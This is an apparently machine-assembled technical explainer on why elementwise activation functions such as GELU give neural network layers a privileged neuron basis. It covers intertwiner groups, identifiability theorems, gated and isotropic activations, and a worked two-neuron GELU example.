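# Why neural network representations are not rotation-invariant: elementwise activation functions and the neuron basis

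## Neurons, directions and what it means to rotate a representation

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or an image, into a series of vectors. Each vector, called a representation of the input, is a list of numbers that one layer computes and the next takes in. In many layers, the network also applies a simple non-linear function to each number separately. This distinguishes the individual numbers, called neurons, from all other combinations of the same numbers. The distinction matters in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute and how. If neurons are special in this way, a researcher can hope to understand a layer by examining them one at a time. Otherwise, a neuron's value mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of axes, like a town's x-coordinate on a map whose grid was drawn at an arbitrary angle.

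### Vectors, axes and features

A list of n numbers specifies a point in n-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. The numbers depend on the choice of axes, called a basis. For example, a town might be 3 km east and 4 km north of you. If you rotate the axes so that the first points straight at the town, its coordinates become 5 km and 0 km. The rotation doesn't change the town's distance from you or the angle between the directions to any two towns.

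In n dimensions, a rotation is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix O, meaning a matrix whose transpose is also its inverse (OᵀO = I). It keeps all lengths and angles and changes only how the vectors sit relative to the axes. (Strictly, orthogonal matrices include mirror reflections too, which makes no difference to anything below.)

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "this text is in French" or "this noun is plural". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as having a direction in the space of representations. If two features are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, the representation contains the sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the two feature directions. The best-known support comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for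 "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The idea that networks represent features as directions is still a hypothesis, and the word "feature" has no agreed definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of a representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors.

A feature direction can lie along an axis, in which case one coordinate carries the whole feature, or it can lie between axes. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a feature spread evenly over all of them contributes only about 1.6% of its length to each coordinate (1/√4,000), so nobody would find it by looking at coordinates one at a time.

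### The vectors inside one transformer MLP

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a stack of layers arranged around a residual stream, which is a running vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. The other layers, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, process each token's vector separately and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

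A plain MLP does the following.

1. It takes in the vector x from the residual stream, usually after a normalisation step that rescales it.
2. It computes the pre-activation z = W_in x + b. Each entry of z is the dot product of x with one row of the matrix W_in, plus a constant, so it measures how far x points in the direction of that row. There are typically four times as many entries in z as in x.
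3. It applies an activation function, here GELU, to each entry separately: hᵢ = GELU(zᵢ). The resulting vector h holds the MLP activations, and each of its coordinates is a neuron.
4. It computes the MLP output m = W_out h, which has the same length as x again. Written out, m is a sum over neurons, in which each neuron contributes its own column of W_out multiplied by its activation hᵢ.
5. It adds m to the residual stream.

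Steps 2 and 4 are matrix multiplications, which mix all coordinates. Only step 3 acts on each coordinate separately, by applying a non-linear function of a single number. Such a function is called an elementwise activation function, and the axes of the layer where it acts are the neuron basis. Even a small model has many neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a count of 239,616 MLP neurons for Google's Gemma-2-2B.

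Strictly, the MLP activations are h, before the second matrix, and their coordinates are neurons. The MLP output is m, after the second matrix, and its coordinates are those of the residual stream. People sometimes say "MLP output" when they mean the activations, or call the coordinates of m "neurons". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work on tracing computations through language models used m as its neuron baseline, although no activation function acts on m.

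### GELU and its relatives

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined the function as

GELU(x) = xΦ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution comes out at or below x. They arrived at it from dropout, a training technique that sets random neurons to zero. Imagine keeping an input x with probability Φ(x) and replacing it with zero otherwise, so that large inputs nearly always survive and very negative ones almost never do. The average result is xΦ(x).

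The older and simpler ReLU is max(x, 0), which returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU is close to ReLU when x is far from zero and differs more when x is near zero. At x = 3 GELU gives 2.996 and at −3 it gives −0.004, but at 1 it gives 0.84 and at −1 it gives −0.16. GELU is smooth, without ReLU's sharp corner at zero. For negative inputs it dips to a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75, then rises back towards zero as x decreases further, so a more negative input can produce a higher output. For positive inputs, *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) bounds the gap between GELU(x) and x by the height of the normal curve at x, which is below 0.005 at x = 3.

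ReLU and GELU also scale differently, though this is less visible on a plot. Doubling a positive input exactly doubles ReLU's output but not GELU's. For example, GELU(2) is 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is 1.68.

ReLU and GELU are both non-linear and both act on one number at a time, which matters more for rotation than their differences. SiLU, which replaces the Φ in GELU with the logistic curve, shares these properties. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) writes all three functions as z·F(z), where F(z) is the probability that z exceeds a random threshold. The functions differ in the distribution of that threshold, which for ReLU is fixed at zero. Meta's Llama 3 models use SiLU in a gated MLP, which multiplies the result by a second vector computed from x. This multiplication is also done coordinate by coordinate, so a gated MLP has a neuron basis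 just as a plain one does.

### Rotating a network that has no activation function

Now take the activation function away. What remains is two matrices in a row, f(x) = W₂W₁x, with the hidden vector W₁x between them. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use this case to explain what rotation invariance means. Choose any orthogonal matrix O, replace W₁ with OW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂O⁻¹. The new network computes

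(W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x = W₂(O⁻¹O)W₁x = W₂W₁x.

The output is the same for every possible input, while the hidden vector has become OW₁x.

Suppose the hidden layer has two coordinates. Originally, the first holds a, the strength of "plural", and the second holds b, the strength of "past tense". After a rotation by 45 degrees, the coordinates hold (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Each is now a mixture, so someone who examined them one at a time would report two confusing neurons that respond to both properties. But the second matrix undoes the mixing, and the network does exactly what it did before, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish the two versions. A training loss that depends only on the outputs is also the same for both, so the data don't favor either one. As Brown and colleagues put it, a single hidden neuron in such a network could represent any feature. All of this still holds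 if the first layer has a constant term, since O can rotate that too.

The argument works for any invertible matrix, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues note for word embeddings. Rotations are the easiest case to think about because they preserve the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them, so anything that goes wrong after a rotation must come from the position of the axes. A general invertible matrix can also stretch the space or move two features closer together.

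The residual stream of a transformer has the same freedom, at least if we ignore the details of normalisation. Layers take information from the stream through one matrix and add to it through another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues therefore conclude that rotating the stream, and all those matrices to match, would not change the model's behaviour. The MLP output m, which the model adds directly to the stream, rotates with it.

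With GELU back in place, the same substitution gives

W₂O⁻¹ GELU(OW₁x).

GELU now sits between O⁻¹ and O, so they cancel only if rotating a vector and then applying GELU gives the same result as applying GELU and then rotating. This does not hold for rotations in general. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) studies which matrices can be moved from one side of an activation function to the other.

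A researcher can still rotate h after the GELU and correct W_out to compensate, because the path from h to m is linear. But the rotated vector can no longer be computed by multiplying x by a matrix and then applying a function to each coordinate separately. The neuron basis is the one in which the layer's non-linear step splits into separate calculations on single numbers. The activation function, rather than the vector space, makes this basis special. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) likewise treats the individual neuron as a by-product of the functions that designers choose, and proposes activation functions that treat all directions alike.

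### What "privileged basis" does and does not claim

Axes with this special status are usually called a privileged basis. In 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues wrote that one occurs when some aspect of the architecture "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions", and gave ReLU as an example. They counted MLP activations as having a privileged basis, and the residual stream and the MLP output as not having one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes the order of events more carefully. An activation function breaks the symmetry between directions, which makes the axes special and *potentially* encourages features to align with them. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) narrows the term further, to only the directions that a function's form singles out, and leaves any tendency of representations to gather around them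 to be tested separately.

So a privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions, and features may or may not align with it. Three claims hide in the looser uses of the phrase:

- **The architecture distinguishes the neurons.** This is algebra. One can settle it by reading the layer's equations, before any training has happened.
- **Training tends to align features with neurons.** This depends on the task, the loss and the optimiser. It holds if a network with its features along neurons performs better than one with the same features in between, or if gradient descent reaches it more easily.
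- **The features of a given trained network lie along its neurons.** Only measurements on that network can establish this.

It is tempting to read each claim as following from the one above it, and none does. Consider a ReLU layer in which every pre-activation happens to be positive. ReLU then returns each number unchanged and the layer behaves as a linear one, so its axes are special on paper and make no difference in use. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that one of their small networks would slip into this regime whenever it could. An incentive to align can also lose out to something stronger. In 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw good reasons to expect interpretable MLP neurons in language models, the activation function among them, and then had little success in making sense of the neurons outside a band about 5% of the way through the model. (A neuron that researchers fail to understand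 might still line up with a feature that they have no name for, so this is suggestive and no more.)

Coordinates can stand out even where the forward computation gives them almost no special role. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined unusually large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream and tentatively attributed them to the optimiser.

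### When features and neurons do not match

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars, while a monosemantic neuron responds to a single feature. Polysemantic neurons are common, especially in transformers, and Bereska and Gavves list several possible causes. The simplest is that the features are at right angles to each other but tilted relative to the axes, as in the 45-degree example above.

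Another cause is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with n. A network can use these directions for features, though the features then interfere with one another somewhat. The interference does little harm when the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one input. If the features are merely tilted, some rotation would give each its own axis, but no rotation can do this under superposition because there are more features than axes.

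Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find feature directions that do not lie along neurons. They train this small, separate network to reconstruct a representation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, which has more directions than the representation has dimensions. Training pushes most of the coefficients in the sum to zero, typically through a penalty on their total size. Because the SAE learns its own directions, researchers can train one on the MLP activations, the MLP output or the residual stream, whether or not that vector has a privileged basis.

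## Which changes of basis an elementwise activation function allows

Applying a general rotation before GELU gives a different result from applying it after, but some matrices give the same result either way. For example, swapping two coordinates of the pre-activation swaps the corresponding activations, and swapping the matching columns of W_out then restores the original MLP output. A fairly short calculation finds every matrix with this property.

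### The intertwiner group

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey and colleagues consider the invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every vector x,

where σ is the activation function applied to each coordinate. They call the set of all such A the intertwiner group of σ. (It is a group in the mathematical sense: products and inverses of its members are members too.) B need not equal A. It only has to do after the activation function what A did before it.

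Each member of the group gives another set of weights that computes the same function. Replacing W_in with AW_in, b with Ab, and W_out with W_outB⁻¹ changes the activations to Bh, and B⁻¹ then cancels B just as O⁻¹ cancelled O in the linear network. The same substitution works for a stack of layers, with a separate A for each layer.

For any given A, at most one B can satisfy σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for all x. If σ(0) = 0, setting x to the j-th axis vector shows that column j of B must be σ of column j of A, divided by σ(1). For ReLU, B is therefore A with its negative entries set to zero. The 45-degree rotation has rows (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2, so the only candidate for B has rows (1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. For x = (1, 1), rotating first gives (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 1), which B maps to (0.71, 1.41). The results differ, so the rotation is not in the group.

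### Why each row has only one non-zero entry

The general proof needs very little from σ. Assume that it is differentiable except perhaps at a few corners, and that its graph is not a straight line. Row i of the equation reads

σ(A_i1x₁ + … + A_inxₙ) = B_i1σ(x₁) + … + B_inσ(xₙ).

Differentiating both sides with respect to x_j gives

A_ij σ′((Ax)_i) = B_ij σ′(x_j).

Suppose that row i of A has non-zero entries in two columns, j and k. If we hold x_j fixed and vary x_k, the right-hand side stays constant because it does not contain x_k. On the left, (Ax)_i takes every real value because A_ik is not zero. So σ′ is constant, which makes σ a straight line and contradicts the assumption.

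Each row of A therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, since a row of zeros would make A non-invertible. For the same reason, these entries lie in different columns. A thus reorders the coordinates and multiplies each by a non-zero number. The differentiated equation also forces B_ij to be zero wherever A_ij is zero, so B does the same reordering. The remaining question is which numbers c have a β such that σ(cx) = βσ(x) for all x.

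The requirement of one non-zero entry per row rules out almost all rotations. In an orthogonal matrix that meets it, each of those entries must be 1 or −1, so the matrix only reorders the axes and possibly reverses some of them. Orthogonal matrices in 4,000 dimensions form a continuous family with about 8 million free parameters (n(n − 1)/2), and the ones that meet the requirement are isolated points in it. In two dimensions, a quarter turn is allowed for functions such as tanh, which satisfy σ(−x) = −σ(x). For ReLU and GELU, the only orthogonal matrices allowed are the identity and the swap of the two axes.

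In high dimensions, some reordering of a random vector's coordinates comes close to the result of rotating it, but the right reordering differs from one vector to the next, so no single relabelling of the neurons can replace the rotation. *Relative Representations* (García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues, 2024) cites this approximation result for vectors with normally distributed coordinates. The relative error shrinks about as fast as ln(m)/√m in m dimensions.

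### The groups for common activation functions

Godfrey and colleagues worked out the groups for most of the functions listed here. In *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2024) added the group for sine, except at certain frequencies, and recovered the known result for tanh by the same method.

| Activation function | Allowed A | Matching B | Orthogonal matrices among the allowed A |
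|---|---|---|---|
| identity, σ(x) = x | every invertible matrix | A | all |
| sigmoid | permutations | A | permutations |
| GELU | permutations | A | permutations |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | permutations with positive rescaling | A | permutations |
| tanh, sine | permutations with sign changes | A | permutations with sign changes |
| normal density curve | permutations with sign changes | A without its minus signs | permutations with sign changes |
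| power x^d, d ≥ 2 | permutations with any non-zero rescaling | A with each entry raised to the power d | permutations with sign changes |

ReLU allows scaling by any positive factor because max(0, cx) = c·max(0, x) when c is positive. The definition needs a separate B because an activation's input and output can scale by different factors. For example, doubling the input of x³ multiplies its output by eight.

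These symmetries matter in practice when one network takes another's weights as input. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues built such a network so that permuting the input network's neurons or flipping their signs does not change its output. They tested it on sine networks that each encode one image of a clothing item. It identified the type of clothing correctly for 81% of them, compared with about 75% for the best earlier design, which accounted only for permutations.

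For ReLU, the group also determines the axes. Every member of the ReLU group maps the set of n rays (half-lines from the origin) along the positive axes to itself, and Godfrey and colleagues prove that every invertible matrix with this property is a member. They also prove that if the whole group maps a finite set of rays to itself, each of those rays lies along an axis, in the positive or negative direction. A ray with two or more non-zero coordinates cannot belong to such a set, because the group can multiply one of those coordinates by any positive factor, which produces infinitely many rays. Godfrey and colleagues suggest this theorem as a potential justification for interpreting individual neurons.

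The converse fails for GELU because GELU has fewer symmetries. Permutations fix the ray through (1, 1, …, 1), which is not an axis. We can still recover the axes from GELU by looking at small changes. GELU multiplies a small change in coordinate i by its slope at xᵢ. At a point where all n slopes differ, a small change in x produces a parallel change in the output only if it lies along an axis. In any basis where GELU splits into separate functions of one coordinate each, a small change along a basis vector must also produce a parallel change in the output, so every such basis is the original one with its axes reordered or rescaled.

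### Why GELU does not even allow rescaling

We still have to rule out GELU(cx) = βGELU(x) for every c other than 1. Near zero,

GELU(x) = x/2 + x²/√(2π) − x⁴/(6√(2π)) + …

Replacing x with cx multiplies the first term by c and the second by c². The right-hand side multiplies both by β, so c = β = c². Since c is not zero, c = 1. This argument does not apply to ReLU, which has a corner at zero and therefore no such series.

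Godfrey and colleagues work directly from the definition GELU(x) = xΦ(x). The ratio Φ(cx)/Φ(x) would have to be the same for every x. It is 1 at x = 0, so Φ(cx) = Φ(x) for every x, which again gives c = 1. The same argument works for SiLU, because the logistic function is also non-zero at zero.

A GELU layer shares ReLU's freedom to rescale neurons only approximately. Godfrey and colleagues drew pre-activations X from the standard normal distribution and measured the root-mean-square gap between GELU(λX) and λGELU(X). For large λ, the gap grows like 0.127λ, which is about a fifth of the root-mean-square size of λGELU(X).

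This matters in fine-tuning, where some methods train only factors that multiply the activations. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that whether such factors can merge into the weights before the activation function depends on that function. By the algebra here, positive factors can merge into W_in with ReLU, but with GELU only a factor of 1 can. With either function, the factors can merge into W_out.

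### The part of GELU that depends on the basis

The proof gives a yes-or-no answer, which says nothing about how strongly a GELU layer depends on its axes. For that, it helps to split GELU in two:

GELU(x) = x/2 + r(x), where r(x) = x(Φ(x) − ½).

The remainder r is an even function, meaning that r(−x) = r(x), because both of its factors change sign together. Now rotate a vector, apply GELU to each coordinate, and rotate back:

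O⁻¹GELU(Ox) = x/2 + O⁻¹r(Ox).

The first term is the same for every rotation, so only r depends on the basis. ReLU splits the same way into x/2 + |x|/2, and SiLU into x/2 + (x/2)tanh(x/2).

The size of r relative to the linear part is 2Φ(|x|) − 1, the probability that a standard normal draw lands within |x| of zero. This is 8% at x = 0.1, 38% at 0.5, 68% at 1 and 99.7% at 3. If all the pre-activations of a GELU layer stay within 0.1 of zero, the layer does little more than halve them, and its axes hardly matter. ReLU has no such range, because |x|/2 equals x/2 in magnitude however small x is. For pre-activations drawn from the standard normal distribution, r accounts for about 41% of the mean squared activation with GELU, and |x|/2 accounts for 50% with ReLU.

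The dependence on the neuron basis also disappears for large positive x, where r(x) approaches x/2 and the two parts add up to x. If a group of neurons stays above 3 on every input of interest, GELU passes their values on almost unchanged, so the group acts as a linear layer. You can rotate these neurons among themselves, add a constant to each to bring the rotated values back above 3, and cancel the effect of the constants after W_out. Within that group, there is no more reason to study individual neurons than mixtures of them. A neuron that stays far below zero contributes almost nothing. The neuron basis therefore matters most for neurons that cross the bend in GELU near zero as the input changes.

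### Gated units

In a gated MLP such as Llama 3's, the activations are

h = SiLU(W_gx) ⊙ (W_ux)

where ⊙ is the coordinate-by-coordinate product. Write g = W_gx and u = W_ux. There are now two vectors to transform before the non-linear step, so we look for matrices A_g, A_u and B with

SiLU(A_gg) ⊙ (A_uu) = B(SiLU(g) ⊙ u) for all g and u.

Both sides are linear in u, which makes the proof even shorter than before. Comparing what multiplies u_j in row i gives

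(A_u)_ij · SiLU((A_gg)_i) = B_ij · SiLU(g_j).

If row i of A_u had non-zero entries in columns j and k, then SiLU((A_g g)_i) would depend on g_j alone and also on g_k alone, so it would have to be constant, which it isn't. So row i of A_u has a single non-zero entry, in some column j. The equation then implies that (A_g g)_i depends only on g_j, so row i of A_g has its single non-zero entry in the same column. By the argument used for GELU, that entry is 1. The entry of A_u can be any non-zero number, and the corresponding entry of B equals it.

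A gated layer therefore allows permutations, which must act on both branches together, and any rescaling of the ungated branch, including by negative factors. If you reverse the sign of one row of W_u and of the matching column of W_out, the model's output stays the same, but that neuron's activations all change sign. So whether a gated neuron fires positively or negatively on French text is a matter of convention, unlike for a plain GELU neuron. The size of a gated neuron's activations is also arbitrary until you multiply by the length of its column in W_out.

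### Functions that treat all directions alike

Non-linearity by itself does not single out any axes. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* defines an isotropic activation function as one that satisfies

f(Ox) = Of(x) for every orthogonal matrix O.

All such functions have the form f(x) = x·g(‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of x and g is a function of one number. By the definition, every rotation or reflection that leaves x in place must also leave f(x) in place. In two or more dimensions, only multiples of x stay in place under all of these rotations and reflections, so f(x) must be a multiple of x. The multiplier must be the same for all vectors of the same length, since some rotation carries each of them to any other. For example, f can shrink every vector x to length tanh(‖x‖) without changing its direction.

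With such a function, every rotation of the layer leaves the network's output unchanged, as in the linear case. The layer is still non-linear, because g can be non-linear. Unlike ReLU, the function doesn't allow each coordinate to be rescaled separately by a positive factor, because stretching one coordinate changes the length of x by an amount that depends on its direction. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* uses the rotations to remove parameters. Any weight matrix factors as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are orthogonal and Λ is zero off its diagonal. If the activation functions on both sides are isotropic, R and Q can pass through them and merge into the neighbouring matrices. This leaves only Λ between the two layers, so each unit connects to just one unit in the next layer. Doing this to every second matrix removes close to half the parameters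 of a deep, wide network and changes its output only by rounding error. R and Q could not pass through GELU in this way. Networks with isotropic functions can also be trained, and their representations can then be compared with those of ordinary networks.

### From one layer to the function of a whole network

The intertwiner equation has to hold for every vector in n dimensions and for all n coordinates of the result. A real MLP imposes weaker conditions. Its pre-activations W_in x + b are computed from a vector x that typically has only n/4 entries, so they lie in an affine subspace of at most n/4 dimensions. The proof requires varying one coordinate while holding another fixed, which may be impossible within that subspace. W_out then maps the n activations to a vector with fewer than n entries, so two different values of h could give the same m. A network might therefore have symmetries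 that are not in the intertwiner group.

A rotation can leave a network's output unchanged even if it is not in the activation function's intertwiner group. For example, if two neurons have the activation function x² and the network adds their activations, the output is z₁² + z₂². This is the squared length of the pre-activation vector, so no rotation of that vector changes it. Yet the intertwiner group of x² contains no rotation by 45 degrees. The output is invariant because the output weights on the two squares are equal.

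Ruling out other changes that preserve the function requires an identifiability theorem, which states that the function a network computes determines its weights up to a known list of changes. Sussmann (1992), in *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map*, proved one for tanh networks with one hidden layer and one output. If no neuron in such a network is redundant, the only networks of the same kind that compute the same function are those obtained by reordering its neurons and flipping signs. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues describe a related result by Chen and colleagues, that permutations and sign flips are the only smooth transformations of a tanh network's weights that preserve its function.

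In a ReLU network, let w_j be row j of W_in. Neuron j switches on at the surface where w_j·x + b_j = 0, so the output has a crease there. If no two neurons share a surface, their creases cannot cancel, and any other network that computes the same function must have creases in the same places. Rotating W_in replaces its rows with mixtures of the original rows, which moves the creases, and no choice of W_out can move them back.

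GELU is smooth and has no creases, but a similar theorem holds. Consider an MLP with output

m(x) = c + Σ_j a_j GELU(w_j·x + b_j),

where a_j is column j of W_out and c is a constant vector. Assume that no w_j or a_j is zero, and that no two neurons have equal or exactly opposite values of (w_j, b_j). Suppose that a second MLP of this kind computes the same function for all x. Then the neurons of the two networks match one to one, with the same a_j and the same (w_j, b_j), except that some may have the signs of both w_j and b_j reversed. There may be more neurons than inputs.

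The proof uses the second derivative of GELU, which is (2 − z²) times the normal density at z. Differentiating the output twice along a straight line through the input space removes the linear parts and leaves a bell curve multiplied by a quadratic for each neuron. For almost any line, different neurons give bell curves with different centres or widths, and such curves cannot cancel one another. So every bell curve in one network must also occur in the other. This does not determine each neuron's sign, because the second derivative is even. Since GELU(z) = GELU(−z) + z, flipping a neuron's sign leaves a linear term, and a set of neurons can be flipped together only if these terms sum to a constant, which c can absorb.

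The theorem thus excludes every rotation that combines two or more rows of W_in. It concerns the directions that the neurons read from, but does not establish whether any of them corresponds to a single feature.

The condition about redundant neurons matters in practice. Two neurons with identical input weights and opposite output weights cancel out, so their shared input weights can point in any direction without changing the network's function. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue such redundancies for networks with one hidden layer. Their list, which they do not claim is complete, includes the sign reversals available to activation functions that are the sum of an even and a linear part, such as GELU. For ReLU, they show that when there are few inputs relative to their dimension,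 adding redundant neurons can make the similarities between the representations of different inputs correlate almost perfectly with any chosen pattern, or with its opposite, while the function stays the same. Choosing the smallest weights that give the function removes the useless neurons and, under further conditions, leaves only one possible pattern of similarities.

The GELU theorem also requires two MLPs to agree exactly over the whole input space. In a transformer, normalisation confines the MLP's input x to a curved surface of lower dimension, and the proof does not cover agreement on that surface alone. Agreement within some tolerance on a finite set of texts is an even weaker requirement. Two MLPs with quite different neurons might meet it, most easily where pre-activations are small and r adds little to the linear part.

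## A worked example: two features passing through two GELU neurons

A rotation only matters in a layer with at least two neurons. Suppose a two-neuron layer with no bias term carries two features, a and b, and let the same letters stand for their strengths, so a = 0 means the first feature is absent. We can compare two versions of this layer that differ only in the directions that represent the features before the GELU.

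In the aligned version, each feature has its own neuron, so the pre-activations are (a, b) and the activations are (GELU(a), GELU(b)). When feature a has strength 2, GELU distorts it slightly, giving an activation of 1.954 in the first neuron whether or not b is present.

In the rotated version, a lies along (1, 1)/√2 and b along (−1, 1)/√2. The pre-activations are then

z₁ = (a − b)/√2 and z₂ = (a + b)/√2.

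At this point the layer has lost no information. The two directions are perpendicular, so (z₁ + z₂)/√2 equals a and (z₂ − z₁)/√2 equals b. Both neurons respond to both features, but this is not superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines by overlap between feature directions.

### The four cases at strength 2

The table shows what happens when each feature is absent or present at strength 2. The last two columns give the dot product of the rotated activations with each feature direction, the obvious way to read the features back.

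| Features present | Aligned activations | Rotated pre-activations | Rotated activations | Reading of a | Reading of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a alone | (1.954, 0) | (1.414, 1.414) | (1.303, 1.303) | 1.84 | 0 |
| b alone | (0, 1.954) | (−1.414, 1.414) | (−0.111, 1.303) | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| both | (1.954, 1.954) | (0, 2.828) | (0, 2.822) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

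Feature b alone produces a reading of 1.00 for b and 0.84 for a. Feature a alone produces a reading of zero for b, but adding a to b doubles b's reading. The features behave differently because the signs in their directions make a raise both pre-activations, while b raises one and lowers the other, and GELU removes most of the lowered one.

When only b is present, the pre-activations are −b/√2 and b/√2. In the sum of the two activations, the linear parts from the earlier split of GELU cancel and the even parts add up. This leaks into the reading of a, which becomes (b/2)·erf(b/2), where erf(b/2) is the probability that a standard normal draw lands within b/√2 of zero. The reading of b is exactly b/2, so the leak is a fraction erf(b/2) of it, or 11% when b has strength 0.2, 52% at strength 1 and 84% at strength 2.

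### What a linear readout can recover

The feature directions might be the wrong directions to read along. W_out can use any weights, so another linear readout might separate the features.

A correct readout of a would return 2 for a alone, 0 for b alone and 2 for both, so its value for both features is the sum of its values for each alone. The aligned activations add in the same way, but the rotated ones do not. The rotated activations for a alone and b alone sum to (1.192, 2.606), whereas both features together give (0, 2.822). A linear readout that is correct in all three cases must give the same value for these two vectors, so its weights must be orthogonal to their difference, (−1.192, 0.216). Only multiples of (0.18, 1) meet this condition. Those weights give 1.54 for a alone and 1.28 for b alone, so no multiple of them returns 2 for a and 0 for b. The same argument rules out a linear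 readout of b. Adding a constant term does not help, because it must be zero for the readout to return 0 when neither feature is present.

The intertwiner group already rules out a matrix that undoes this rotation on every input. Here three inputs are enough to expose the problem.

With the weights and constant that minimize the largest of the four errors, the readout of a is off by up to 0.38 and that of b by up to 0.46, about a fifth of the feature's strength. A threshold at half the strength would still classify all four cases correctly. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) distinguish between separating the cases and reading out accurate values. They call a feature weakly linearly represented if some hyperplane separates the inputs with it from the inputs without it. Their stricter standard requires a linear readout that stays within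 a small error of the right value on every input. They prefer the stricter standard for studying computation because, even when two features are each separable, their conjunction may still be inseparable after another MLP.

A non-linear readout can remove the leak completely. Subtracting 0.84 from the reading of a and applying ReLU gives 0, 1.00, 0 and 1.15 in the four cases. A later layer could do this with a single neuron, although the threshold of 0.84 works only for this strength of b.

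Sparsity also helps. If the two features rarely occur together, the readout doesn't have to be correct in the last row of the table, where both are present. The weights (1.414, 0.121) read a correctly in the first three rows, and (−1.414, 1.414) do the same for b. In the last row, these readouts give 0.34 for a and 3.99 for b instead of 2 for each. But if each feature is present in 2% of inputs, independently of the other, they occur together in only about 1% of the inputs that contain either. The weights for a are also tuned to strength 2, so when b is present alone at strength 1, they give −0.17 instead of 0.

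With many features on shared neurons, a network may be unable to cancel every leak this way. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a toy network with 100 features, each present with probability 0.02. Its loss raises errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large leaks heavily. When only one feature is active, the network returns it at less than its true strength, and the shortfall is almost the same for every feature. The paper attributes this to interference, since shrinking the output for an active feature also shrinks its leaks into the many inactive ones.

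### From two neurons to a wide layer

The leak of 0.84 depends on pre-activations large enough to reach the bend in GELU. If a feature of strength 2 is spread evenly over 4,000 neurons, with random signs, each pre-activation has a magnitude of only 0.03. GELU roughly halves values this small, so the feature comes through at half strength and almost undistorted. Its leak into another randomly chosen direction is typically about 0.0004.

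So in a wide layer without constant terms, a single feature of ordinary strength gives little evidence that the axes are special. Pre-activations reach about 1 only if one feature has a strength of about 63 or roughly a thousand features of strength 2 are active at once. Constant terms can make the axes matter even for small signals, because they place neurons at different points on GELU's curve, where the slopes differ.

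Measurements on a small language model suggest that single neurons receive mixtures of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studied TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which writes simple children's stories, using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one set of features. At a given neuron and token, the largest feature supplied an average of 30% of the total input, with contributions counted by absolute value. In the rotated example, each feature supplies 50% when both are present, and in the aligned version one feature supplies all of the input. The 30% figure depends partly on the crosscoder, because penalizing mixed inputs during the crosscoder's training raised it to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction, while the language model stayed the same.

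### When the mixing is useful

For small strengths, we can see what the mixing consists of. The earlier split and Taylor series give GELU(x) ≈ x/2 + x²/√(2π). The linear parts of the two activations return a/2 and b/2 along the feature directions. For the squared parts, we need

z₁² + z₂² = a² + b² and z₂² − z₁² = 2ab.

The reading of a adds the two activations and the reading of b subtracts the first from the second, each divided by √2. Therefore

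reading of a ≈ a/2 + (a² + b²)/(2√π),
reading of b ≈ b/2 + ab/√π.

With both features at 0.2, each approximate formula gives 0.1226, close to the exact value of 0.1223. With both at 2, the approximation is too inaccurate to be useful, giving 3.26 when the exact value is 2.00.

The term ab/√π is zero unless both features are present. It is interference if a later layer uses b by itself, but it is the intended output if the GELU layer is supposed to compute the conjunction "a and b".

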